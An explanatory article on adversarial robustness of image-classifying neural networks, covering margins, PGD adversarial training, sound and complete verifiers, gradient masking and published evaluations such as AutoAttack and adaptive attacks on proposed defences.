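# Verifying the adversarial robustness of trained neural networks, and how verification relates to robust training

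## What does it mean for a trained network to be adversarially robust?

A machine-learning model is adversarially robust if small, deliberately chosen changes to an input do not change its answer. Most of the research concerns neural networks that classify images, because a network can label ordinary photographs very accurately and still fail on altered copies that look identical to a person. Neural network verification aims to prove that a trained network is robust, or to find an input that shows it is not. Robust training aims to make the network robust during training. Both are based on the mathematical problem of finding the worst input in a small region.

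### Classifiers and adversarial examples

A classifier assigns each input one label from a fixed list. The input itself is a list of numbers. A picture from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, is 784 of them, one brightness value between 0 and 1 for each pixel of a 28-by-28 grid. These numbers pass through layers of simple units, or neurons. Each unit multiplies the values from the layer before by its own weights, adds up the products and a constant (the bias), and applies an activation function to the sum. The usual choice in verification research is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU:

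ReLU(z) = max(0, z)

A ReLU unit passes a positive sum through unchanged, in which case it is on, and replaces a negative sum with 0, in which case it is off. Once the on/off state of every unit is fixed, the whole network reduces to a single linear formula, which is easy to analyse, but n units can have up to 2ⁿ combinations of states. In *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2017), Katz, Barrett and colleagues worked on prototype networks for aircraft collision avoidance that had 300 ReLUs each.

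The last layer produces one number per label, called a score or logit, and the network's answer is the label with the highest score. Many systems convert the scores to percentages before showing them, but the conversion keeps their order, so proving which label has the highest score also proves which answer the network gives.

An adversarial example is an input changed, within agreed limits, to make a network answer wrongly. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, showed that a barely visible change to an image could do this. They found the change by maximising the network's error, and the same change could cause errors in a second network trained on different images.

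Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that many small pixel changes can add up to a large change in a network's output. Suppose a score is a weighted sum of n pixels and the weights have average magnitude w. An attacker who moves every pixel by ε, up or down according to the sign of its weight, shifts the score by ε × w × n. With 784 pixels, an average weight magnitude of 0.05 and a change of 0.1 per pixel, the shift is almost 4. Random noise of the same size shifts the score far less because its effects mostly cancel. An attack based on this idea, with ε = 0.25, raised a simple linear classifier's error rate on MNIST to 99.9%.

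### What the attacker may change

Whether a network is robust depends on which changes to its input are allowed. The perturbation set of an input x, written S(x), contains every changed version of x that the attacker may use. It is usually every point within a distance ε of x, where ε is called the radius and the distance is measured by a norm, a rule for the size of a change. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single coordinate, and the ℓ2 norm is straight-line distance. If the input has two numbers, the points within ε of x form a square under ℓ∞ and a disc under ℓ2.

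The ℓ∞ and ℓ2 norms can rank the same two image changes in opposite orders. Changing all 784 pixels of a digit by 0.1 has size 0.1 in ℓ∞ and 2.8 in ℓ2. Changing one pixel by 0.9 has size 0.9 in both norms, so it is the larger change in ℓ∞ but the smaller one in ℓ2.

Goodfellow and colleagues chose ℓ∞ because a sensible classifier should not react to differences that the image format discards. Digital images often store 8 bits per pixel, which discards any difference below 1/255 of the brightness range. Common test radii are larger: 0.1 and 0.3 on MNIST, and 2/255 and 8/255 on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) pointed out in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* that an attacker who may change each pixel by more than half the brightness range can turn any picture into a uniform grey, so no classifier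 can be robust at that radius.

### The margin, and robustness at one input

The margin at an input is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class. If f gives the scores and y is the correct label, then

m(x) = f_y(x) − max over i ≠ y of f_i(x)

and the answer is right exactly while m(x) is positive. A network is locally robust at x if the smallest margin over the perturbation set is positive:

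min over x′ in S(x) of m(x′) > 0

This reduces a claim about infinitely many inputs to the sign of one number. Only the sign matters, because multiplying the last layer's weights and biases by ten makes every margin ten times larger without making the network more robust.

Local robustness is defined at one input, and most verification tools check one input at a time. In the field's annual contest, each problem consists of a network, a property to check and a time limit (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). A typical property is defined by one image and one ε. A proof for that image does not guarantee robustness at other images, so researchers have long wanted a property that covers the whole input space.

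A definition of global robustness cannot require that any two inputs within ε of each other, anywhere in the space, receive the same label. Any classifier that uses more than one label has a boundary somewhere, and points on opposite sides of it can be arbitrarily close together. Katz and colleagues therefore proposed a weaker condition, that no label's score should differ by more than a set amount between two nearby inputs. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (Athavale, Teuber and colleagues, 2026) requires the labels to agree only when the network is confident about both inputs. *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition* (2024) notes that the meaning of global robustness varies from study to study.

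Global properties are also much harder to check. The verifier has to reason about two runs of the network at once, and because the inputs range over a wide region, it can identify fewer ReLUs as always on or always off. In 2017, Katz and colleagues' tool could handle several hundred units for local robustness and a few dozen for global robustness. Athavale and colleagues raised the feasible network size for their confidence-based property from 15 ReLUs to 500, while local tools can handle networks with thousands of neurons. The usual practice is therefore to check local robustness on each input in a test set and report robust accuracy, the percentage of inputs that the network classifies correctly everywhere in their perturbation sets.

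### Training against the worst case

Ordinary training adjusts a network's weights, written θ, to make the average loss small. The loss L is a number that grows as the network's answer gets worse. Mądry and colleagues put an attacker inside this average:

minimise over θ: the average over (x, y) of [ max over x′ in S(x) of L(θ, x′, y) ]

The inner maximisation keeps the network's weights fixed and searches for the permitted version of each input that gives the highest loss. The outer minimisation then changes the weights to lower the loss on those versions. Problems of this form belong to robust optimisation, a branch of mathematics about making decisions that must work even in the worst case.

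With two classes, the standard cross-entropy loss equals log(1 + e^(−m)), where m is the margin. The loss rises as m falls and equals log 2, about 0.69, when m is zero. With more classes, a loss below log 2 still guarantees a positive margin. So if the true inner maximum of the loss at some input is below log 2, the network is locally robust there. Computing that maximum exactly is hard because, as Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) point out in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, it amounts to solving the verification problem itself, so training has to use an estimate.

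Projected gradient descent (PGD) supplies the usual estimate. It begins at a random point of the perturbation set and computes the gradient of the loss, which shows for each coordinate whether raising or lowering it would increase the loss. It then moves every coordinate by a fixed step α in the harmful direction. The projection comes next: any coordinate that has left its permitted range returns to the nearest permitted value. For an ℓ∞ set, one round is

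x_new = Π( x_old + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x_old, y)) )

where ∇ₓ L is the gradient with respect to the input and Π is the projection. On MNIST, Mądry and colleagues trained against 40 such rounds with a step of 0.01 and a radius of 0.3. (The name is a little confusing, since the attack climbs the loss. It descends on the negative of it.) A single full-sized step of ε from the original input gives the fast gradient sign method, the earlier and weaker attack of Goodfellow and colleagues. PGD follows local slopes, so it can miss an adversarial example that exists.

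For each batch of training inputs, adversarial training runs PGD against the current network, replaces the inputs with the altered versions that PGD returns, and takes an ordinary training step on those. Danskin's theorem justifies this step when the loss is smooth and the attack finds the true maximum. Neither condition holds for ReLU networks, as Mądry and colleagues acknowledged, but the loss on attacked inputs still fell steadily in their experiments. Their MNIST network classified 98.8% of unaltered test digits correctly and 89.3% under their strongest PGD attack. Their CIFAR-10 network classified 87.3% of unaltered pictures correctly and 45.8% under attack at 8/255. Small networks that could learn the task with ordinary training predicted the same class for every input when trained adversarially.

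### What a verifier's answer is worth

A verifier takes a network, an input and a perturbation set, and returns one of three answers: robust, not robust (usually with a counterexample), or unknown. It is sound if it never wrongly answers "robust". It is complete if, given enough time, it always reaches a correct yes or no. A verifier that is complete in this sense is also sound, but a sound verifier may not be complete, and a program that always answers "unknown" is sound but useless. A program that tests a thousand random points and declares the network robust if none of them fails is unsound, even if it is often right.

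Verifiers give up completeness mainly for speed. *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2019) surveys methods that are all sound, but some use a simplified model of the network that includes outputs the network could never produce, so they can fail to prove a property that is true. The scoring at VNN-COMP 2026 treated unsoundness as much worse than incompleteness. A correct proof or a valid counterexample earned 10 points, an "unknown" earned nothing, and a wrong answer lost 150. Li, Xie and Li (2020), in *SoK*, class certificates with a small, stated chance of error as probabilistic verification.

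Sound verifiers and attacks both say something about robust accuracy, from opposite sides. Take a test set, and let certified accuracy be the share of inputs that a sound verifier proves robust. Each of those inputs really is robust, so certified accuracy cannot exceed robust accuracy. Now let attack accuracy be the share that the network still classifies correctly after a given attack. An input that is robust survives every attack that stays within its perturbation set, so robust accuracy cannot exceed attack accuracy. Therefore

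certified accuracy ≤ robust accuracy ≤ attack accuracy

A stronger attack lowers the upper bound on a network's robust accuracy, and a stronger verifier raises the lower bound. A complete verifier with unlimited time would make the two bounds equal.

The gap between certified accuracy and accuracy under attack depends heavily on the network. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, trained a CIFAR-10 network with a method that makes verification easier. At radius 2/255, their verifier proved 65.08% of the test images robust, and 68.39% were still classified correctly under AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks. The network's robust accuracy therefore lies between those figures, which are 3.3 points apart. An adversarially trained network of the same architecture did better under attack, at 72.41%, but they put its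 certified accuracy at about zero after the verifier failed to prove any of the first ten images robust within 1,000 seconds each. Given only these two measurements, its robust accuracy could be close to 72% or far below it.

### A network small enough to check by hand

Consider a network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and two hidden units:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)
h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

It chooses between two labels, A and B. The score of A is always 2.5, and the score of B is h₁ + h₂. If A is the correct label, the margin is

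m(x) = 2.5 − ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

If the original input is (0, 0) and the attacker has an ℓ∞ radius of 1, the perturbation set is the square in which x₁ and x₂ each run from −1 to 1. Athavale and colleagues use the same two hidden units in an example with inputs between 0 and 1, where the first unit never receives a negative sum. On the larger square, each unit is on over one half and off over the other. In verification, such units are called unstable.

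At the centre, both hidden units output 0 and the margin m is 2.5, so the network correctly answers A. At (0, 1), the first unit outputs 1, the second outputs 0, and the margin drops to 1.5. At (−1, 0), both units output 0 and the margin is 2.5 again. These are only three of the square's infinitely many points, so they don't show whether m stays positive on the whole square.

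## Why check a network that was already trained to be robust?

A developer who has used adversarial training can reasonably argue that no further check is necessary. The training lowers the worst-case loss, and a low enough worst-case loss rules out every adversarial example in the perturbation set. Mądry and colleagues saw this guarantee as a main advantage of the robust-optimisation view.

The argument is valid, but during training developers see only PGD's estimate of the worst-case loss, averaged over the training inputs. The estimate is too low whenever the attack misses the worst points. Even if the attack finds them, robustness on the training inputs may not carry over to new ones. And when developers save time by training against a one-step attack, the network can learn to resist that attack while losing all resistance to others.

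### When the attack misses the worst case

The evidence that PGD comes close to the true maximum is experimental. For each of several test images, Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points and recorded the final losses. The end points lay far apart, but their losses were similar, with no extreme outliers. Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would do much better than PGD. They compared this to cryptography, where a system counts as secure if no attacker with realistic computing power can break it. Their conjecture is weaker than the guarantee in the defender's argument, and they acknowledged that isolated points with a much higher loss could still exist.

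A failed search for adversarial examples can make a network look more robust than it is. Mądry and colleagues trained an MNIST network against ℓ∞ changes, and it also seemed to resist very large ℓ2 changes, up to a radius of 4.5. In a 2019 revision of their paper, they accepted that PGD had overestimated the network's ℓ2 robustness and that an attack using no gradients showed it to be much more fragile. They suspected that the cause was the first layer, where training had produced units that output zero for any pixel below a threshold. Below that threshold the gradient is also zero, so it gives PGD no direction in which to change the pixel, a problem called gradient masking.

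The same thing happens in the two-unit network from the previous section. In the quarter of the square where x₁ is below −|x₂|, both hidden units are off, so the margin is 2.5 and the gradient is zero. If PGD starts there, it never moves and returns a margin of 2.5, even though the margin at (0, 1) is only 1.5.

Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, gave the gap a name. They defined a network's obscurity to an attack as

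obscurity = true adversarial risk − risk measured with that attack

where adversarial risk is the average worst-case loss. Obscurity is never negative, so it does not behave like ordinary sampling error. A larger test set gives a better estimate of ordinary accuracy, but a weak attack errs in the same direction on every image, and testing it on more images does not help.

With better-chosen attacks, Uesato and colleagues cut the accuracy of several published defences from as much as 75% to 10% or less. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) says that other researchers soon refute most papers that propose a defence. Adversarial training held up much better. Uesato and colleagues' adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network kept 47% accuracy against PGD, a gradient attack, at 8/255. To check whether masked gradients had weakened that attack, they also tried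 SPSA, which estimates slopes by comparing the network's scores at pairs of nearby points. SPSA left 51% accuracy, and it succeeded where PGD failed on only 0.2% of images.

That is evidence in the defender's favour, although Uesato and colleagues called it far from conclusive. The evidence comes from comparing one search with another, and both could miss the same adversarial example.

### From training inputs to new ones

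Even a perfect attack during training would not have made the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues robust on new images. The conference version of their paper, published in 2018, reports that the network classified 100% of its training images correctly under PGD (as did their MNIST network). Training had therefore succeeded completely on those images, as far as PGD could detect, but the network classified only 45.8% of test images correctly under the same attack.

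Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, asked whether a better training method could close this kind of gap. They studied an artificial problem simple enough for proofs, in which two classes form round clouds of points in d dimensions, centred at θ and −θ. The coordinates of θ have a typical size of 1, and the noise in each coordinate is much larger, at a constant times d^(1/4).

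One labelled example is enough to reach 99% ordinary accuracy. The learner uses the example as the weights of a linear classifier, reversing the signs if the example came from the second class. Errors in the individual weights mostly cancel when the classifier adds up d coordinates, while the useful part of the score is about d.

An ℓ∞ attacker can stop the errors from cancelling by moving each coordinate by ε in the harmful direction, which shifts the score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. With one example, the weights are mostly noise of size d^(1/4), so the shift is roughly ε × d^(5/4), which exceeds d once ε is larger than about d^(−1/4). Averaging n examples shrinks the noise by a factor of √n, so the shift falls below d when n reaches about ε²√d.

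Schmidt and colleagues proved that no learning algorithm can do much better. With fewer than about ε²√d / log d examples, any classifier's expected error under attack is close to one half, no better than always giving the same answer. At a fixed ε, quadrupling the number of dimensions roughly doubles the number of examples needed for robustness, but one example is still enough for ordinary accuracy.

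The theorem applies to Gaussian data, which photographs are not, so it does not give the number of images that CIFAR-10 would need. The number also depends heavily on the structure of the data. In a second artificial problem, where every coordinate is either +1 or −1, a simple thresholding step removed the need for extra examples. MNIST is similar in that its pixels are mostly close to black or white, and Schmidt and colleagues found only a small gap between robust accuracy on its training and test images.

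Longer training can widen the gap. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, tracked a CIFAR-10 network during adversarial training at radius 8/255. Its error on test images under PGD fell to 43.2% shortly after the first cut in the learning rate (the size of each weight update), then rose to 51.4% by the end of training, while the loss on attacked training images kept falling. On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, the error at 4/255 rose from 62.7% to 85.5%. They called this robust overfitting. Stopping training early worked about as well as any remedy they tried, and with it the basic PGD method matched newer algorithms that had seemed better.

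The remedy for this gap is to check the network on inputs that were not used in training. A verifier needs such inputs too, because a proof that every training image is robust could be as misleading as the 100% above. On fresh inputs, the remaining uncertainty is sampling error, which for 10,000 randomly chosen test images is at most about one percentage point either way at 95% confidence. Developers who use early stopping also need a separate validation set, because choosing the version with the best test score makes that score slightly too high.

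### Collapse under one-step training

PGD with k steps makes training about k + 1 times as expensive, so a one-step attack is an attractive substitute. Mądry and colleagues tried both on CIFAR-10. Their results for the larger of two networks, at radius 8/255, were:

| Training method | Unaltered test images | One-step attack | 20-step PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 32.7% | 3.5% |
| One-step attack | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% |
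| PGD | 87.3% | 56.1% | 45.8% |

The network trained on the one-step attack looks the most robust of the three when tested with that same attack. It was more accurate on attacked images than on unaltered ones, which is a sign that something is wrong, because a real worst-case search could never raise accuracy. But PGD fooled the network on every image.

Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, found that one-step training can work if the attack starts from a random point in the perturbation set. They trained a CIFAR-10 network to about 45% accuracy under PGD in six minutes. But the method was sensitive to the step size. Accuracy under PGD was 46.06% with a step of 1.25ε and 0.00% with a step of 2ε, although the larger step gave slightly higher accuracy on unaltered images (86.05% against 83.81%). They called this sudden collapse catastrophic overfitting.

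Catastrophic overfitting is a different failure from robust overfitting, and testing on new images with a one-step attack does not reveal it. *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) describes one run in which accuracy under PGD fell suddenly at around the 13th pass through the data, while accuracy under the one-step attack jumped on both training and test images. According to *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020), the network learns to mask its gradients, so that they no longer point towards adversarial examples. Researchers still design training methods to address the problem, as in *SORA* (2026).

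A short PGD run on a few training images is enough to catch the collapse, and Wong and colleagues used one to decide when to stop training. They expected readers to doubt a defence trained with a weak one-step attack, so they also ran an exact verifier on two small MNIST networks, one trained with that attack and one with PGD. At radius 0.1, the verifier proved 96.8% of test images robust for the one-step network and 96.7% for the PGD network. Accuracy under PGD was 97.53% and 97.66%, respectively. For these networks, one-step training worked as well as PGD training, which takes more computation. Because the verifier is exact, that finding holds at this radius against any future attack.

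However, they had trained both networks for a radius of 0.3, and the verification problem at that radius was too large to solve in reasonable time. The problems for networks trained on larger datasets were also too large. In all those cases, including that of the fast CIFAR-10 network, they could test robustness only with attacks.

### An early test with an exact verifier

The 2017 preprint by Mądry and colleagues cites no work on verification. The conference version cites one verification study, *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples* (2017) by Carlini, Katz and colleagues, as evidence that its own defence "reliably increased the robustness" to any ℓ∞ attack. The study addressed the then-open question of whether training against a strong attack protects a network from every attack or only from the existing ones.

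Carlini, Katz and colleagues needed a network small enough to verify exactly, so they used a fully connected MNIST classifier with 24 hidden units per layer, fewer than 100 in total, and about 20,000 weights. It classified 97% of digits correctly. They trained one version normally and another with the adversarial training method of Mądry and colleagues.

They then took ten test images and, for each, tried to make the network give each of the nine wrong labels. This produced 90 cases per network. In every case they wanted the smallest change that would produce the chosen label, which they found in two stages:

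1. A strong gradient-based attack, due to Carlini and Wagner, found an adversarial example at some distance from the original image. The smallest possible distance could not be larger than this.
2. Reluplex, an exact verifier, determined whether any adversarial example existed within a shorter distance. A counterexample lowered the upper limit on the smallest distance, and a proof that none existed raised the lower limit. They repeated the question, halving the interval, until the two limits were less than 0.001 apart.

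An attack alone gives only an upper bound on the distance to the nearest adversarial example. If adversarial training had only made close adversarial examples harder to find, the distance found by the attack would have grown while the true smallest distance stayed the same.

With ℓ∞ distance, Reluplex finished 35 of the 90 cases on both networks. In those cases, adversarial training raised the average smallest change from 0.039 to 0.165, which is 4.2 times as large. (The paper reports a 423% improvement, but that is the ratio, and the increase is 323%.) The distances found by the attack rose from 0.042 to 0.18, so they exceeded the true minimum by a similar proportion on both networks. Adversarial training had therefore not simply made the attack worse at finding small changes.

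Although adversarial training improved robustness on average, it made the network less robust in 7 of the 35 cases, where the smallest change that causes a misclassification shrank by an average of 12.8%. Saying that it "reliably" helps is therefore an overstatement. In many cases, the nearest adversarial example was also 30% or 40% closer than the best one the attack had found, because the gradient first led the attack away from it.

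Ten images and one tiny network are limited evidence, and the 35 cases are the ones Reluplex could finish, not a random sample of the 90. The average of 0.165 is also well below the 0.3 that Mądry and colleagues used as their MNIST radius. Still, this was an early proof that a defence designed without proofs in mind had made a network more robust in most of the cases examined, even against attacks nobody had yet invented.

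Carlini, Katz and colleagues also noticed that the adversarially trained network was easier to verify. Reluplex finished 81 of that network's 90 cases, compared with 38 for the ordinary network. They suspected this was because fewer ReLUs switched on or off between the original image and the adversarial one, but when they counted, they found no significant difference.

### Testing and verification

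In a 2017 blog post, Ian Goodfellow and Nicolas Papernot described testing as running a system under a number of conditions and watching for faults, and verification as giving a convincing argument that the system will not misbehave under a very broad range of conditions. By this definition, an attack is a test, even though it searches for conditions that cause faults.

Jung and Szyller (2026), in *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*, point out that a single adversarial example cannot contradict a reported accuracy of 90% under attack, because that figure already allows for failures. A certificate for a particular input is a much stronger claim, and one counterexample inside the certified radius would disprove it.

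Jung and Szyller also argue that accuracy under attack is a poor guide to the inputs that are easiest to attack. They relabelled 1% of CIFAR-10 training images with the most plausible wrong class, choosing images near the network's decision boundary, and then trained the network adversarially. When the network had learned the wrong label for one of these images, a small change to the image restored the original label 91% of the time. An ordinary attack on correctly classified images succeeded 37% of the time. The comparison is somewhat unfair, since a wrong label is probably easier to change than a correct one. Still, it shows that attacks can succeed on nearly every input in one group even when they succeed much less often on average.

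Verification also requires developers to state exactly what they want to prove, which may differ from what the training encouraged. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) reports such mismatches even for simple robustness properties. One common definition of robustness requires the network's scores to change by at most a set amount δ, and another requires only that the label stay the same. In the two-unit network, moving the input from (0, 0) to (0, 1) raises the score of B from 0 to 1, but the label stays A. With δ = 0.5, this change violates the first definition but not the second.

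### Law and standards

Some of the demand for such evidence comes from outside research. Article 15 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of robustness and, where appropriate, measures against adversarial examples. It does not require a mathematical proof. The international standard ISO/IEC 24029-2, published in 2023, sets out a methodology for assessing neural networks with formal methods, the family of techniques that includes verifiers. Aviation software already needs detailed evidence of safety before approval. In 2023, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency and the manufacturer Collins Aerospace published a joint report, ForMuLA, on using formal methods to help approve machine-learning systems.

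## What can an attack show, and what can it not?

A successful attack proves that the network is not robust at a given input and radius. It produces a point x′, and anyone can check that x′ lies in the perturbation set and that the network misclassifies it. The proof is valid regardless of how the attack found x′.

A failed attack does not prove that a network is robust, because robustness is a claim about every point in the perturbation set and an attack tries only some of them. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, describe this as an asymmetry in which an attacker needs only one way to defeat a defence, while a defender must show that no attack can succeed. A failed attack is still some evidence of robustness, but the strength of that evidence depends on how likely the attack was to succeed if an adversarial example existed, and nobody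 knows that probability for a realistic network.

Many verifiers try an attack before attempting a proof, because a successful attack is conclusive and takes little compute to find. In one MNIST experiment in *Veriphi* (Deshmukh, Savin and Arya, 2026), quick attacks disproved robustness for 40% of the samples, so those samples needed no formal verification.

### An attack that never moves

Take the two-unit network from the first section and replace the constant 2.5 with 1.5. The margin becomes

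m(x) = 1.5 − ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

At the original input (0, 0), the margin is 1.5 and the network correctly predicts A. At (1, 1), the first hidden unit outputs 2 and the second outputs 0, so the margin is −0.5 and the network predicts B. The point (1, 1) is in the perturbation set, so it is an adversarial example.

PGD does not find it when started at (0, 0). Both hidden units receive a sum of exactly 0 at that point, where the ReLU has a corner and no single slope. Standard software uses a slope of 0 there, so the gradient is zero and PGD stays at (0, 0). It returns a margin of 1.5 however many rounds it runs.

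Starting from a random point usually works. If both units are on, PGD raises x₁ until it reaches 1, where the margin is −0.5. If only the first unit is on, PGD raises both coordinates and ends at (1, 1), and if only the second is on, it ends at (1, −1). But PGD still never moves if it starts in the quarter of the square where both units are off, so a random start gets stuck with probability 1/4. The probability that k independent restarts all get stuck is

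(1/4)^k

which is about 1 in 1,000 for five restarts and 1 in a million for ten.

For this network, ten failed restarts would be excellent evidence of robustness. But the calculation requires a map of the whole square, which would make the attack unnecessary. In general, if a fraction p of starting points leads to an adversarial example, k restarts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. If p were one in a million, even the 100,000 restarts that Mądry and colleagues ran on each of several images would all fail about 90% of the time.

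With the constant back at 2.5, PGD ends at the same points, where the margin is now 0.5. The smallest margin on the square is therefore at most 0.5, but it could be lower somewhere else.

### Gradient masking and obfuscated gradients

Gradient masking can arise during training, as it did in the MNIST network with thresholds in its first layer and in networks that collapse under one-step training. Athalye and colleagues call the masking "obfuscated gradients" when the design of the defence causes it.

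"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. The defences had no proof of robustness but were meant to withstand an attacker who knows the network and the defence. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and the paper's new attacks defeated six of those completely and one partially.

Some of the seven defences process the input with an operation that has no useful gradient. Thermometer encoding, for example, replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000. A tiny change to the pixel usually doesn't change the row, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. Athalye and colleagues used the real encoding to compute the network's output and a smooth approximation to compute the gradient. On CIFAR-10 at radius 0.031 (about 8/255), their attack reduced accuracy from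 the reported 50% to 0%. For a version that added adversarial training, it reduced accuracy from 80% to 30%, which is worse than adversarial training alone.

Other defences make random choices each time they run, so the gradient from one run is a poor guide to the next. One such defence randomly resized and padded each image. Athalye and colleagues reduced its accuracy from 32.8% to 0% by averaging the gradient over many random draws, although its designers had called an attack over many random choices "computationally impossible".

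A defence can also pass the input through a long loop of calculations, in which gradients shrink towards zero or become extremely large. PixelDefend uses such a loop to "clean" an image before classifying it, and its reported accuracy was 46%. Accuracy dropped to 9% when Athalye and colleagues bypassed the loop to compute the gradient.

Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training was one of the two defences that did not rely on obfuscated gradients. Its accuracy under these attacks was 47%, consistent with its reported results.

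Athalye and colleagues also listed five warning signs of masked gradients:

- A one-step attack does better than an attack with many steps.
- An attack that cannot see inside the network does better than one that can.
- An attack with no limit on the size of the change still fails on some inputs.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples where a gradient attack does not.
- A larger radius does not make the attack succeed more often.

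PGD started at (0, 0) in the two-unit network shows the last three. It stays stuck even with an unlimited radius. Random sampling soon finds a failure, because 9/64 of the square (about 14%) is misclassified.

Gradients can be unsound even when none of these signs appear. Athalye and colleagues cautioned that their list might not cover every case, but it became common to treat the list as a sufficient test. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) studied defences that inject random noise into the network and concluded that the list is not a conclusive test.

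### Attacks designed for one defence

An adaptive attack is designed after a defence is complete, with full knowledge of how that defence works. Few papers on defences included one in 2017, but by 2020 nearly all did. To find out whether this made the newer defences more trustworthy, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, attacked thirteen from leading conferences. They defeated all of them, at least in part, using only known techniques. Their designers had already tested most of these defences with adaptive attacks.

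The table shows six of their results on CIFAR-10. The radius is about 8/255 except for ensemble diversity, where it is 0.01.

| Defence | Accuracy in the original evaluation | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|
| k-winners-take-all, with adversarial training | 50.0% | 0.16% |
| Error-correcting codes | 57% | under 5% |
| Ensemble diversity | 48.4% | 0% |
| Mixup inference | about 57% | 43.9% |
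| ME-Net, with adversarial training | about 50% | 32% |
| Asymmetrical adversarial training (generative version) | 55% | 37% |

The last three defences kept some robustness, but their new ideas contributed little or none of it. Mixup inference averages the network's scores over mixtures of the input with other images. The network had been adversarially trained and reached 42.5% without any mixing. ME-Net deletes random pixels and reconstructs the image. Combined with adversarial training, it did worse than adversarial training alone, which gives over 40% on the same architecture. This is probably because the attack used to train ME-Net was too weak to find the worst cases.

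Accuracy under attack can depend heavily on the effort put into the attack. One example is the ensemble diversity defence, which trains several networks to disagree about the wrong classes and combines their answers. Its designers attacked it with ten steps of PGD and measured 48% accuracy. Tripling the step size cut this to 26%. Using 50 steps brought it to 20%, 250 steps to 10%, and three restarts per image to 7%. Tramèr and colleagues then used an attack that starts from a badly distorted, misclassified image and follows the decision boundary back towards the original. Accuracy fell to 5%, and to 0% after a few repetitions. The network was the same throughout, so its robust accuracy at that radius was already 0% when the first attack measured 48%.

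Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, since no single strategy would have worked on all thirteen defences. If so, the reliability of an attack-based evaluation depends partly on the evaluator's skill and patience. The evaluator is often the designer of the defence, who has little reason to want the attack to succeed.

### AutoAttack

*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack, a test that needs no tuning. It runs four attacks with fixed settings and counts the network as failing on an image if any of them succeeds.

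Two of the four attacks are versions of PGD that adjust the step size automatically. They start with a step size of 2ε and check progress at set intervals. If fewer than 75% of recent steps raised the loss, or if the best result has stopped improving, they halve the step size and return to the best point so far.

These two versions differ in the loss they try to raise. The first uses cross-entropy, which can mask gradients when the network is very confident. With two classes, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss is the gradient of the margin multiplied by −1/(1 + e^m). At a margin of 20 this factor is about two billionths in size, and at a large enough margin the computer rounds it to zero. A developer could cause this by multiplying the last layer's weights and biases by a large constant, which changes none of the network's answers. The second version avoids the problem by dividing the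 margin by another difference between scores. In its basic form, for a correctly classified image, the loss is

DLR = −m(x) / (highest score − third-highest score)

Multiplying every score by the same constant leaves this ratio unchanged. AutoAttack uses a variant that targets nine wrong classes in turn. On one CIFAR-10 defence, the attack left 79.67% accuracy with the cross-entropy loss and 41.16% with the DLR loss. On another, it left 89.48% and 0.00%, respectively.

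The third attack, FAB, searches for the smallest change that crosses the decision boundary. The fourth, Square Attack, uses random search and needs only the network's scores, so masked gradients do not affect it. In the two-unit network with the constant 1.5, two of the square's four corners are adversarial examples, so a random search over the corners would find one almost at once.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 deterministic networks from recent papers on defences. Accuracy was lower than the published figure for all but one, and in that case the difference was 0.03 points. It fell by more than 10 points for 13 networks and by more than 30 points for 8 of those. They also tested nine randomised defences, and accuracy was lower than published for all nine.

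Croce and Hein recommended AutoAttack as a minimum test, not a final one, and the k-winners-take-all defence shows why. It keeps only the largest outputs in each layer and sets the rest to zero, so a tiny change in the input can make the network's scores jump. For one adversarially trained version, AutoAttack reduced accuracy under attack from the reported 52.4% to 18.50%. That would be enough to show that the original claim was wrong, but a tailored attack by Tramèr and colleagues reduced another version's accuracy to 0.16%.

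### From 47% to 44%, and to 75%

The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues has been tested this way more than most. Their paper reported 45.8% accuracy under 20-step PGD at 8/255. The network that Croce and Hein evaluated classified 87.14% of unaltered images correctly and had a published robust accuracy of 47.04%, which AutoAttack reduced to 44.04%. About 300 of the 10,000 test images had therefore been wrongly counted as robust.

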